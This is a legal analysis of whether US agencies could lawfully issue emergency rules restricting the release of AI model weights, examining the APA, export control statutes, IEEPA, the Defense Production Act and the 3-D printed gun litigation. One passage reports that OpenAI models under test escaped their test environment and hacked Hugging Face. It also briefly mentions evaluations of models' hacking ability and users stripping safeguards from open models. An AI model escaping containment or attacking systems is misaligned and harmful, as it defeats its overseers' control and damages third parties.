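# Administrative Law Limits on Emergency Federal Rules Restricting the Release of AI Model Weights

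## How federal rules are made and what an emergency rule on model weights would do

US federal agencies make rules that bind the public much as statutes do, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for making them. An agency ordinarily publishes a draft, takes public comments, responds to them and waits some weeks before the rule takes effect, which takes at least months in total. An agency that wanted to stop a company from publishing an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, might have only days. Whether it could lawfully act that fast depends largely on which statute it relied on and how willing a court would be to interpret that statute as granting a power over AI that Congress never spelled out.

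### Where an agency's power comes from

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law, and an agency has only the part of that power that a statute gives it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) says agencies can issue binding rules "if authorized by Congress". The Department of Agriculture's *Rulemaking Process*, which describes the department's own practice, says officials must determine whether they have that authority before they begin.

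For exports, the main source of authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). As the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explained in 2026, ECRA authorises the President to regulate exports of technology and directs the President to act primarily through the Commerce Department. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An emergency does not expand this authority, so a rule that restricts conduct the statute does not cover is invalid, however good the reasons for it.

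The APA defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. In practice a rule usually covers everyone who does a certain thing, while an order settles the position of a named party. BIS also has a quicker tool, the "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce sent one in June 2026 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a customer sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the department's statutory power. A command to one company about its future conduct can fit the words "or particular" in the APA's definition, which blurs the line between rule and order.

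An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules and to send significant drafts to the White House for review. It imposes no duties on private companies. To regulate private conduct directly, a President needs a source of legal power, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers certain foreign transactions after the President declares an emergency. For example, the government's pre-release review of AI models in 2026 was formally voluntary, and the compulsion came from export controls. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the review was after that.

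A press release has less legal force than any of these. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation on exports of advanced chips and model weights, and that it planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) examined the episode, and the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule was still legally in effect. The rule would not have stopped an open release anyway, because it exempted publicly available models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

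### The ordinary steps and how long they take

Section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code sets out the procedure for making federal rules. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces the text, which fits on a page.

Subsection (b) requires the agency to publish a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and either give its terms or describe the issues. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 rules from initiation to final text and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14, though GAO cautioned that the sample did not represent all agencies. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen put the figure for economically significant rules at about two and a half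 years from their first listing in the regulatory agenda. Some of that time goes to White House review, and 10 of the 12 rules in GAO's sample that went through it came out changed.

Subsection (c) then lets interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". It sets no minimum comment period. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days, and in 2017 a group of senators tried to write into law a period of 30 days, or 60 for major rules, according to *Who Opposes the (Revised) Regulatory Accountability Act?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026). After the period closes, the agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) traces this duty to Supreme Court case law. The final rule includes a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose.

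FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity* gives a median of 168 days from proposal to final rule for 100 recent rules. Excluding the comment period, that leaves agencies around four months to read comments, revise the rule and reply. An older study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found a median of twelve months, which they considered quick, according to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency*. Rulemaking can take far longer where industry resists. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* found that the four rules the federal workplace safety agency issued during the period studied took a decade on average.

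Under subsection (d), the finished rule cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. The Congressional Review Act generally requires a 60-day wait for a major rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The Federal Register also normally takes three or four days to publish a rule, according to a guide on JD Supra, and The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay* reports gaps of weeks or months between White House clearance and publication.

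In the best case, a rule would take effect 66 days after officials learn of the danger. This assumes that they have a finished draft that day, allow 30 days for comment and answer every comment overnight. It also allows three days to publish the proposal, three to publish the final rule and 30 before the rule takes effect. A major rule, which has a 60-day wait, would take effect on day 96.

Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. An agency may also skip notice and comment for good cause, and Congress can waive the procedure in another statute. Agencies do use these exceptions. The Cato study counted 22 final rules issued without a proposal.

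### Model weights and the pressure to act within days

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Leading US developers have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The files are large but manageable; those for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, total 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

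After that the developer cannot take the model back. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a contrasting case, in which Anthropic disabled the two models for every customer in the world because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time after receiving its letter in June 2026. No company can do that to copies on other people's machines. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) adds that users can sometimes strip the built-in safeguards from an open model in minutes. A regulator who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has to act before the release or settle for limiting the spread of copies.

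Kimi K3 shows how short the interval can be. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026, promised the weights by July 27, and released them on that date. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within Commerce, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. Officials who first read the assessment on publication had four days before the release, and two of those fell on a weekend, when the Federal Register does not appear. They had no time with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the weights came out on June 16 and CAISI (2026) dated its evaluation July 8.

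The findings on Kimi K3 were mixed. It never achieved the most severe kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the attack once in ten tries. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. An official could use these results to justify either acting quickly or waiting.

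### What a mistaken ban would cost

A rule that blocked a harmless or useful model would forfeit the large benefits of open weights. NTIA, the Commerce office that advises the President on telecommunications, says open models bring less wealthy groups into AI research and reduce the market power of a few large developers. A licence would not preserve much of this. Critics of export controls on open models argue in Just Security that developers would have to check their users' identities, which defeats the purpose of an open release.

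Restricting the release of weights can also harm security. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, their safety filters interfered because the work required entering real attack commands. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to assist with developing exploits. If a licence rule had kept the model off the internet in June for that reason, Hugging Face would have needed another tool to analyse the attack.

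It is also unclear how much a ban would improve safety. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's view that a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since published weights are "shared globally in minutes". MacCarthy answers that US law can reach hosting sites and cloud companies, and that dangerous models would be much less attractive if people had to look for them underground. That answer is fair for US services, but it does not cover a foreign developer who publishes an equally capable model. Uren cites a finding by the UK institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, a US rule might delay a capability's spread by some months, which could be enough time to patch software but would not prevent the public from eventually getting the capability.

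Comments matter here because a first draft is often wrong. The Supreme Court has said that notice and comment gives an agency "a chance to avoid errors", and a hurried evaluation leaves much to correct. For example, Kimi K3's overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The two institutes disclosed both limitations themselves, but outside engineers might have found others or shown that a cheaper safeguard would be enough.

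In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules and found that 32% of the proposed duties reached the final text in recognisable form. The figure overstates the change, because a heavily reworded duty counts as gone, and it does not show that comments were the cause. Still, the public must comply with the first draft of an emergency rule.

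The strongest argument for acting quickly supports a short restriction. Nobody can reverse a mistaken release, but an agency can later lift a mistaken restriction, though the delay will have hurt those who had to wait. This argument weakens with every month the restriction stays in place without public comment.

### The example rule

The following example is hypothetical. A US company has announced that it will publish the weights of a new model on a Friday. On Monday, CAISI finds that the model can break into widely used software without human help, at a level that no downloadable model has reached. On Thursday, 72 hours later, Commerce publishes a rule in the Federal Register that takes effect immediately. It requires a licence from Commerce before anyone can offer the weights of a model with that capability for download. The rule covers every developer and hosting site, and Commerce invites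 comments for the next 60 days. This is an interim final rule, meaning that it takes effect before the public comments on it.

The timetable is tight but possible. BIS filed an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those three days do not include drafting. To publish a rule within three days of a finding, Commerce would almost certainly need to have drafted the text in advance, with the description of the capability left blank.

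The example rule has two versions with identical wording. Version A is issued under ECRA, which exempts actions taken under it from most of the APA, while Version B is issued under a statute that leaves the APA in force.

In either version the company could sue on the Thursday, with its release due the next day. A judge would take the questions in roughly this order:

1. Does the APA apply? In Version B it does. In Version A the company would have to look for some narrower ground on which a court can hear it.
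2. If the APA applies, was it lawful to skip comment? Commerce would have to bring the rule within the foreign affairs exemption or show good cause.
3. Does the statute give Commerce the power to license the publication of model weights? Skipping comment lawfully does not settle this, and neither does the danger of the model.
4. Is the reasoning adequate? Commerce would have to defend the rule on what it knew, and wrote down, by the third day.
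5. What remedy follows if the rule fails? A stay would suspend it while the case ran, and vacatur would cancel it for everyone. Under either one the company could post the weights that afternoon, and a government victory on appeal would come too late to retrieve them.

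## Which statutes could support the rule and how much of the APA each leaves in force

No federal statute expressly authorizes an agency to license the publication of model weights, so Commerce would have to base the example rule on a law Congress wrote for another purpose. Lawyers have proposed overlapping lists of candidates. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* names the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as particularly promising, but concedes that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Lawfare considers the narrower question of whether the President could make model vetting compulsory, and dismisses IEEPA fairly quickly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds the rules on arms exports.

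### The Export Control Reform Act

Version A of the example rule relies on ECRA, the statute that authorises the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the EAR, BIS specifies which items need an export licence. Unlike earlier export statutes, ECRA has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

Under section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, what officials do under ECRA's main subchapter "shall not be subject to" the APA's sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, with two exceptions. Both concern penalties, where the accused still gets a formal hearing. Section 553 is the rulemaking procedure, so Commerce can skip the proposal, the comment period and the 30-day wait without having to show good cause. Sections 554 to 558 mostly govern hearings and licensing decisions. Sections 701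 to 706 let people harmed by an agency sue it and let a court set aside a rule as arbitrary. A company that wanted to stop Version A would therefore need a claim from outside the APA, like those raised in the litigation over 3-D printed gun files.

Congress left section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, off the list of exemptions. That section also requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register, and an agency cannot enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. Commerce can bind one company by letter, but to bind every developer and hosting site quickly, it has to publish the rule.

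The Congressional Review Act, which is in a different chapter of title 5, also remains in force. If the White House classed the example rule as major, the rule would have to wait 60 days to take effect unless Commerce found good cause to waive the delay. This is a weak constraint in practice because the Act bars courts from reviewing that finding.

Section 4821(c) requires the President to notify the Senate's banking committee and the House's foreign affairs committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and to explain its intent and rationale. The subsection sets no minimum notice period, so a notice on Wednesday evening would arguably be enough.

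### Interim controls on emerging technology

ECRA also has a section, 4817, for "emerging and foundational technologies". Mayer Brown reports that Commerce cited section 4817(b)(1) in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and Commerce would probably want to cite it again.

The section, which FindLaw reproduces in full, has two stages. Under subsection (a), the President runs an interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing lists do not cover. The process must take account of the technology's development abroad, the effect of controls on US developers and how well controls limit its spread to foreign countries. It must also "include a notice and comment period". Under subsection (b)(1), Commerce controls exports of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It may use "interim controls", for instance "by informing a person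 that a license is required for export". Section 4821 removes only APA procedure, so it does not remove this comment period, which ECRA itself requires.

It is unsettled whether Commerce can impose an interim control on a technology that it has not yet put through the first stage. The textual argument against this is that subsection (b)(1) covers technology "identified" under subsection (a), and an interim control is one way to control that technology. The word "interim" still has a use on this reading, because months can pass between identifying a technology and writing permanent regulations for it. Soon after ECRA passed, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described the law as effectively requiring a "regular order process" to identify technologies and add controls on them.

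Four House members, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in June 2026 (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process before it identified Anthropic's models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it claimed for skipping that process. (They cited subsection (b)(2)(B), but the comment requirement is in (a)(2)(C).) They also asked whether Commerce would use notice and comment if it meant to apply the control generally, as the example rule would.

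The case for imposing a control before taking comments relies on the section's purpose and on looser language elsewhere in it. Congress's example of an interim control is a licence letter, which officials send when there is no time for anything slower. Such a letter would rarely be useful in an emergency if comments had to come first. Subsection (a) also describes a "regular, ongoing" process that must include a comment period, but it does not expressly require a separate period for each technology or say that comments must come before the first control. BIS has acted on something like this view. In August 2022 it announced that it had identified four technologies under the section, including software for designing advanced chips, and controlled them in an interim final rule that took comments afterwards.

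Officials have not publicly answered the House members' argument. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that licence letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences. Kessler was talking about sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which is separate from public comment.

The identify-first reading fits the words better, since it gives both "identified" and "interim" a meaning. Even under that reading, Commerce could argue that it has already held the comment period, because in November 2018 BIS invited comments on a list of technology categories, including artificial intelligence, that it was considering under section 4817. A court willing to examine the question might doubt that a 2018 invitation to discuss neural networks covered a model that breaks into software without human help. Commerce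 could remove most of that doubt by taking comments on a description of dangerous capabilities now, before any emergency, and keeping the finished text ready.

BIS could also avoid section 4817 and use ECRA's general powers over exports, which have no comment requirement of their own. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for AI models under 0Y521, a temporary category in the EAR for items BIS has not yet classified elsewhere. In January 2020, BIS issued an interim final rule, effective immediately, that placed software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images in this category. A listing lasts a year unless BIS renews it, which suits a restriction justified by an emergency.

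Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, finds that current controls on AI software are narrow and cover only closed-weight AI, so they would not restrict the release of open weights. Cremean adds that many broader controls would be ineffective. Effectiveness is one of the factors in section 4817, and it makes a rule on open weights harder to justify because foreign developers can publish them too.

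### The exclusion for published technology and software

Even if ECRA authorized it, the example rule would conflict with the current EAR. Section 734.7 of title 15 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*) excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once it is "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. The section gives posting on a public internet site as an example, which covers an open-weight release. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far not required licenses under 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's control-list entry for model weights.

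The exclusion has an odd effect on timing. On Thursday the company's weights are an unpublished file on a private server, and the exclusion does not yet apply to them. On Friday the company uploads them and the exclusion applies from then on. A licence requirement that left section 734.7 alone would therefore invite the reply that publication, the very act Commerce wants to stop, takes the file out of its jurisdiction. Commerce would have to amend the section in the same document, with a sentence keeping the weights of the described models subject to the EAR even after publication. Because the exclusion is a regulation and not a statute, ECRA allows Commerce to do that without notice and comment, though it would have to notify the two committees. (Section 4817(b)(4) separately forbids controls on the informational materials that IEEPA protects, and Commerce cannot amend a statute.)

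Section 734.7 contains two exceptions that Commerce could copy. Paragraph (c) keeps certain files for making firearms subject to the EAR when someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a machine tool or 3-D printer. Paragraph (b) keeps some published encryption software subject to the EAR, and its history is the closest precedent for a licence requirement on open weights.

Until the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to Commerce's jurisdiction in 1996, and Commerce then adopted a special definition of export that covered posting encryption source code on an internet site accessible from abroad, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep foreigners out. Clinton's order justified the special treatment by what encryption software can do rather than any information it conveys, and a lawyer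 defending the example rule would make the same argument about weights.

In January 2000 Commerce began letting people post encryption source code without waiting for a licence if they notified the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) cut the reporting requirements again, and today people who openly publish encryption source code have to send an email only if it uses non-standard cryptography. The bureau's guidance, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, gives free apps posted online as a common example of software outside the regulations. This history helps Commerce on the question of form, since the department has controlled published code before, but officials gave up most of that control within a few years, for code that was spreading worldwide regardless.

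### The Arms Export Control Act

The State Department controls exports of weapons under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The President designates "defense articles", which can include technical data and software, and these make up the United States Munitions List. ECRA expressly preserves this power, so a civilian regime for AI would not prevent the State Department from listing a model.

The Arms Export Control Act has no general exemption from the APA like the one in section 4821 of title 50. The State Department's regulations treat administering the Act as a foreign affairs function. If courts accept that description, the department can add an item to the U.S. Munitions List without notice and comment. Judicial review is also narrower than under an ordinary statute, because section 2778(h) of title 22 bars courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defense article. A company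 could still bring other APA claims, for example that the department had misapplied its own regulations.

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to an army, but hospitals and banks use the same ability to repair their systems. The State Department's weapons list fits a model trained for targeting far better than a general assistant that turns out to be good at hacking. The department's regulations also exclude information in the public domain, so a rule issued under them would face a similar publication problem. Commerce could not issue the rule because the power belongs to the State Department.

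### IEEPA and the Commerce rules on foreign technology

IEEPA is the real statute closest to Version B. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act authorises implementing regulations and requires reports to Congress, but it does not expressly exempt those regulations from the APA. Agencies that issue rules under it usually skip public comment by claiming the APA's foreign affairs exemption.

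Companies and individuals can and do sue agencies under the APA over IEEPA measures. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), users of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency, challenged the sanctions on it. A federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its power because some of the service's software was not property, since it ran on its own and nobody could own or control it. Weights are property while they sit on the company's server, but the same difficulty in treating them as property arises once thousands of people hold copies.

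The larger problem is that the example rule covers domestic conduct. A US company would be posting a file it made itself, probably on a US site. The government would have to show that the threat comes from abroad, from foreign hackers who might download the model, and identify a foreign interest in the file before any foreigner has it. IEEPA also protects the exchange of informational materials. These difficulties may explain why LawAI and Lawfare rate IEEPA so differently. LawAI considered a broad programme that also covers hardware, much of which crosses borders and has identifiable foreign buyers, while Lawfare considered a duty on US developers to submit to vetting.

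Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019 under IEEPA, lets Commerce prohibit transactions that pose an undue risk and involve information and communications technology or services from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. BIS runs the programme. Under its regulations, officials reviewing a particular transaction make an initial determination, give the parties 30 days to respond and then make a final determination. Commerce writes rules for whole classes of technology, and it took comments before it restricted Chinese and Russian software in connected cars in January 2025.

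These rules could plausibly apply to US companies that host or use the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, but they cannot apply to a US developer's own model with no foreign supplier. The programme has also been slow. S&P Global reports that in July 2026 a House member asked Kessler why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen identified high-risk sectors for action under these powers.

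### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 has its own rulemaking procedure, in section 4559 of title 50. Regulations under the DPA are exempt from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, but the agency must publish them in the Federal Register and allow at least 30 days for comment. The responsible official can waive these requirements on finding that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make compliance impracticable. The regulation must then be temporary, and the official must publish the finding with brief reasons and allow 30 days for comment before any version becomes final. The agency must respond to the comments in writing. The exemption does not cover sections 701 to 706, so a company could ask a court to review both the rule and the finding of urgency under the APA.

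This procedure would suit the example rule almost perfectly, but the DPA's powers are a poor fit. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the President require businesses to accept and prioritise federal contracts, and that Title III offers financial incentives to domestic industry. The Act's nearest use to AI safety was to demand information. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reports that President Biden invoked it to make developers of especially large models disclose their training activities and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

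Danger to software that runs power stations would probably count as a matter of national defence, because the statutory definition, which the Mercatus Center quotes, includes homeland security. The government's case is weaker on whether Title I authorises this kind of command. Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and a government lawyer might argue that keeping a model off the internet allocates it. But Congress wrote that power to direct scarce supplies to where the country needs them. Published weights are not scarce, and the example rule is meant to stop their supply altogether.

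The DPA is also temporary. Its main powers previously ran to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension to December 11 in its text of a stopgap funding bill, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the bill became law in early September. Under that text, the powers were still in force on December 5, 2026, but had only six days left. For a temporary regulation issued that week, Congress would need to renew the Act before the comment period closed.

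### When the President acts directly

Several of these statutes give their powers to the President, who usually delegates them. If the President instead signed the restriction personally, the APA would not apply to that act. The Supreme Court settled this in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts lost a House seat after the Commerce Department counted federal employees serving overseas in the 1990 census, and the state sued under the APA. The Court held that the President's report to Congress, not the department's earlier figures, was the final act that determined the seats, and that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. The Act's definition neither includes nor excludes the President by name, and the Court would not apply the Act to a President without an express statement from Congress. Courts can still review whether a President's actions comply with the Constitution.

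A presidential order banning the release would therefore need no notice and comment, although it would still need statutory authority. It would also need agency officials to define the capability, receive licence applications and punish violations. The rules those officials write are usually subject to the APA, even when they carry out a presidential order. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down Labor Department regulations that implemented an executive order, and remarked that their basis in the order hardly seemed to shield them from APA review. Some trial judges have made an exception where an official exercises a power that Congress gave to the President personally, treating the official's act as the President's own. The government would probably raise that argument if a company challenged a rule issued under IEEPA.

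### The statutes compared

The table assumes that an agency, and not the President, issues the rule.

| Statute | Power granted | Notice and comment required | APA court review available | Main obstacle for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA, general powers | License exports of items with civilian and military uses | No | No; narrow claims outside the APA survive | The EAR exclude published technology and software, so Commerce must amend them |
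| ECRA, section 4817 | Control exports of emerging and foundational technologies, including by interim controls | Yes, when identifying the technology; whether an interim control can come first is disputed | No; narrow claims outside the APA survive | The same exclusion, plus the dispute over identification and the bar on controlling informational materials |
| Arms Export Control Act | License exports of items on the Munitions List | Yes, unless the foreign affairs exemption applies | Partly; courts cannot review the designation of an item | A general-purpose model is a poor fit for a list of weapons |
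| IEEPA | Regulate transactions involving foreign interests in a declared emergency | Yes, unless an APA exemption applies | Yes | The release is domestic, and the Act protects informational materials |
| Executive Order 13873 rules, under IEEPA | Prohibit risky technology transactions with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries | Yes for new general rules, unless an APA exemption applies | Yes | They do not cover a US developer's own model |
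| DPA | Prioritise contracts, allocate supplies and gather information | Yes, 30 days under its own terms, with a waiver for urgent temporary rules | Yes | It has no clear power to forbid publication, and its main powers expire on December 11, 2026 |

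## What courts can still review under export control law: the 3-D printed gun files

Version A of the example rule rests on ECRA, which withdraws APA review. The best guide to what courts can still review is six years of litigation over computer files for 3-D printing guns. Like model weights, the files could not be recalled once they were online for anyone to download. The government first fought to keep them offline and later agreed to release them, and both positions led to lawsuits.

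### Posting as exporting

Defense Distributed is a nonprofit that designs files for making firearms on 3-D printers and computer-controlled milling machines. In 2012 it began offering them online for free, including the files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the State Department asked the group to take the files down on May 8, 2013. The department reasoned that the files might be technical data related to weapons on the Munitions List, that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export, and that exporting them required prior approval. Defense Distributed complied, but copies stayed up on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

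The group then asked the department to rule on whether the Munitions List covered the files. The regulations call for a preliminary answer within ten working days, but the group was still waiting nearly two years later, and it sued in Texas in April 2015. About a month later, the department decided that the list covered some of the files. According to the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2015), the suit raised five claims, including that the department had no statutory power to require approval before publication. Other claims relied on the First, Second and Fifth Amendments.

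The trial judge refused to suspend the requirement while the case ran, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one. The majority compared the harm each side would suffer from a wrong interim decision, without deciding whether the requirement was constitutional. It held that the trial judge could reasonably put national security ahead of the group's "very strong constitutional rights". The majority relied heavily on the fact that publication could not be undone. Weinberg explains in *an early look at how courts think about exporting* that the majority recognised that a file stays online even after the person who posted it takes it down. The group could still publish if it eventually won, but a government victory after publication would achieve little.

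Judge Edith Jones dissented, questioning both the restriction's constitutionality and the government's account of the danger. Five judges voted to have the full court rehear the case, but that was not enough (Blackman, 2017, *5th Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc in Defense Distributed*). The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2018.

### The settlement and the 2019 order

The government had won at every stage and was still defending its position in the Texas court in April 2018. Later that month it reached a tentative settlement that gave Defense Distributed most of what it wanted. The State Department promised to propose a rule removing the files from the Munitions List. In the meantime, it would lift the control through a "temporary modification" of the list and send the group a letter approving the files for unlimited release.

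The department published the proposed rule on May 24 without mentioning 3-D printing. Comments closed on July 9, and the settlement became public the next day. On July 27 the department issued the modification and the letter without considering the comments. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle three days later, and Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the modification on July 31, one day before Defense Distributed's announced release date. His order restored the legal control but could not retrieve copies of the files, which the group later said it had posted on July 27, as soon as it received the letter.

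Lasnik cancelled both documents in November 2019. His opinion, the Western District of Washington's *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), rests on two grounds. One is that the government had not notified two congressional committees, which the Arms Export Control Act requires at least 30 days before it removes an item from the Munitions List. The department argued that this duty applied only when it removed a whole category of weapons. Lasnik answered that the statute refers to items, and that a later notice could not cure a removal that had already taken effect.

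The other ground was that the decision was arbitrary and capricious. Congress had told the department to consider world peace, national security and foreign policy, but officials had considered only whether small-calibre firearms gave the United States a critical military advantage. They had earlier found that undetectable plastic guns could help assassins and terrorists, but did not explain why they abandoned that finding. Lasnik did not consider the First Amendment because the department had not relied on it.

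Lasnik first had to decide whether he could hear the case. The Act bars courts from reviewing the "designation" of items as defense articles. He held that removing an item was a different decision, which Congress had left open to review.

### The transfer to Commerce

In January 2020 the State Department tried again with a final rule, issued after a comment period, that moved most small-calibre firearms and their files to Commerce's control. Commerce had originally planned to apply its existing Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which do not cover published files. After commenters objected, it added an exception, paragraph (c) of section 734.7, to keep gun files posted online subject to the EAR. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the new control was too weak.

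In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (W.D. Wash. 2020), Judge Richard Jones blocked the transfer of the files on March 6, three days before it was due to take effect. He found that the states would probably win on lack of notice. The public must be able to anticipate a final rule from the proposal, but neither proposal mentioned gun files, and he wrote that paragraph (c) of the final rule "seemingly comes out of left field". He also saw serious questions about whether the State Department had explained its change of position, and he rejected its claim to the foreign affairs exemption because it lacked evidence.

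Jones acknowledged, however, that ECRA appeared to exempt the Commerce rule, taken alone, from APA review. He therefore blocked only the State Department's rule, and only as it applied to gun files, so the files stayed on the Munitions List. But his main criticism was of a paragraph in Commerce's rule, so he was in effect using his review of the State Department's rule to correct Commerce's.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on review

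On April 27, 2021, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected that approach in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*. Judge Ryan Nelson, joined by Judge Jay Bybee, held that neither rule was reviewable. Judge Robert Whaley, a trial judge sitting on the panel, dissented.

The judges disagreed about whether courts could review the State Department's rule removing the gun files from its list of defense articles. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President "designate" defense articles and bars courts from reviewing those designations. Nelson found no separate grant of power to remove items. Since Presidents had been removing them for decades, he reasoned that the power to designate had to include the power to undo a designation, and that "designate" had to have the same meaning in the bar on review. Whaley replied that Congress had treated removals separately when it required 30 days'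 notice for them. Courts presume that people can challenge agency action unless there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant otherwise, and Whaley did not think a statute open to two plausible readings met that standard. Nelson's reading explains better where the removal power comes from, though Whaley had a fair point that the presumption should decide close cases.

All three judges agreed on the Commerce rule, the part of the case that matters for Version A, that amending the EAR is a function exercised under ECRA, which exempts such functions from APA review. The majority went further. The federal government can be sued only with its consent, which the APA gives for most challenges to agencies. Because ECRA makes that part of the APA inapplicable, the majority reasoned, Congress had made Commerce's decisions under ECRA "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

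Whaley would have kept the injunction. He noted that the department received about 3,000 comments during the comment period, few of them about gun files, while the government received more than 106,000 emails about them after the settlement came out. The majority observed that some commenters had spotted the issue, but it did not base its decision on whether the notice was adequate. It ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

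The trial judge had found a probable procedural defect, and the appeals court threw out the case without deciding whether he was right. A court has to decide whether it can review what officials did before it decides whether they broke the law. In Version A, Commerce would still have to obey ECRA's requirements, but a company could not enforce them through the APA.

### Loosening a control and tightening one

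The analogy with the example rule is imperfect because, apart from the Texas case, this litigation attacked a loosening of controls, while the example rule would impose one. The bar on review applies either way, since ECRA exempts Commerce's "functions" without distinguishing between adding and removing a restriction. But the 30-day notice that the State Department failed to give in 2018 is required only when it removes an item, so it would not delay a new listing. Whaley's argument for reviewing removals would also be of little help to an AI company, because he thought Congress had chosen to "err on the side of regulation" and leave new designations to the President's discretion.

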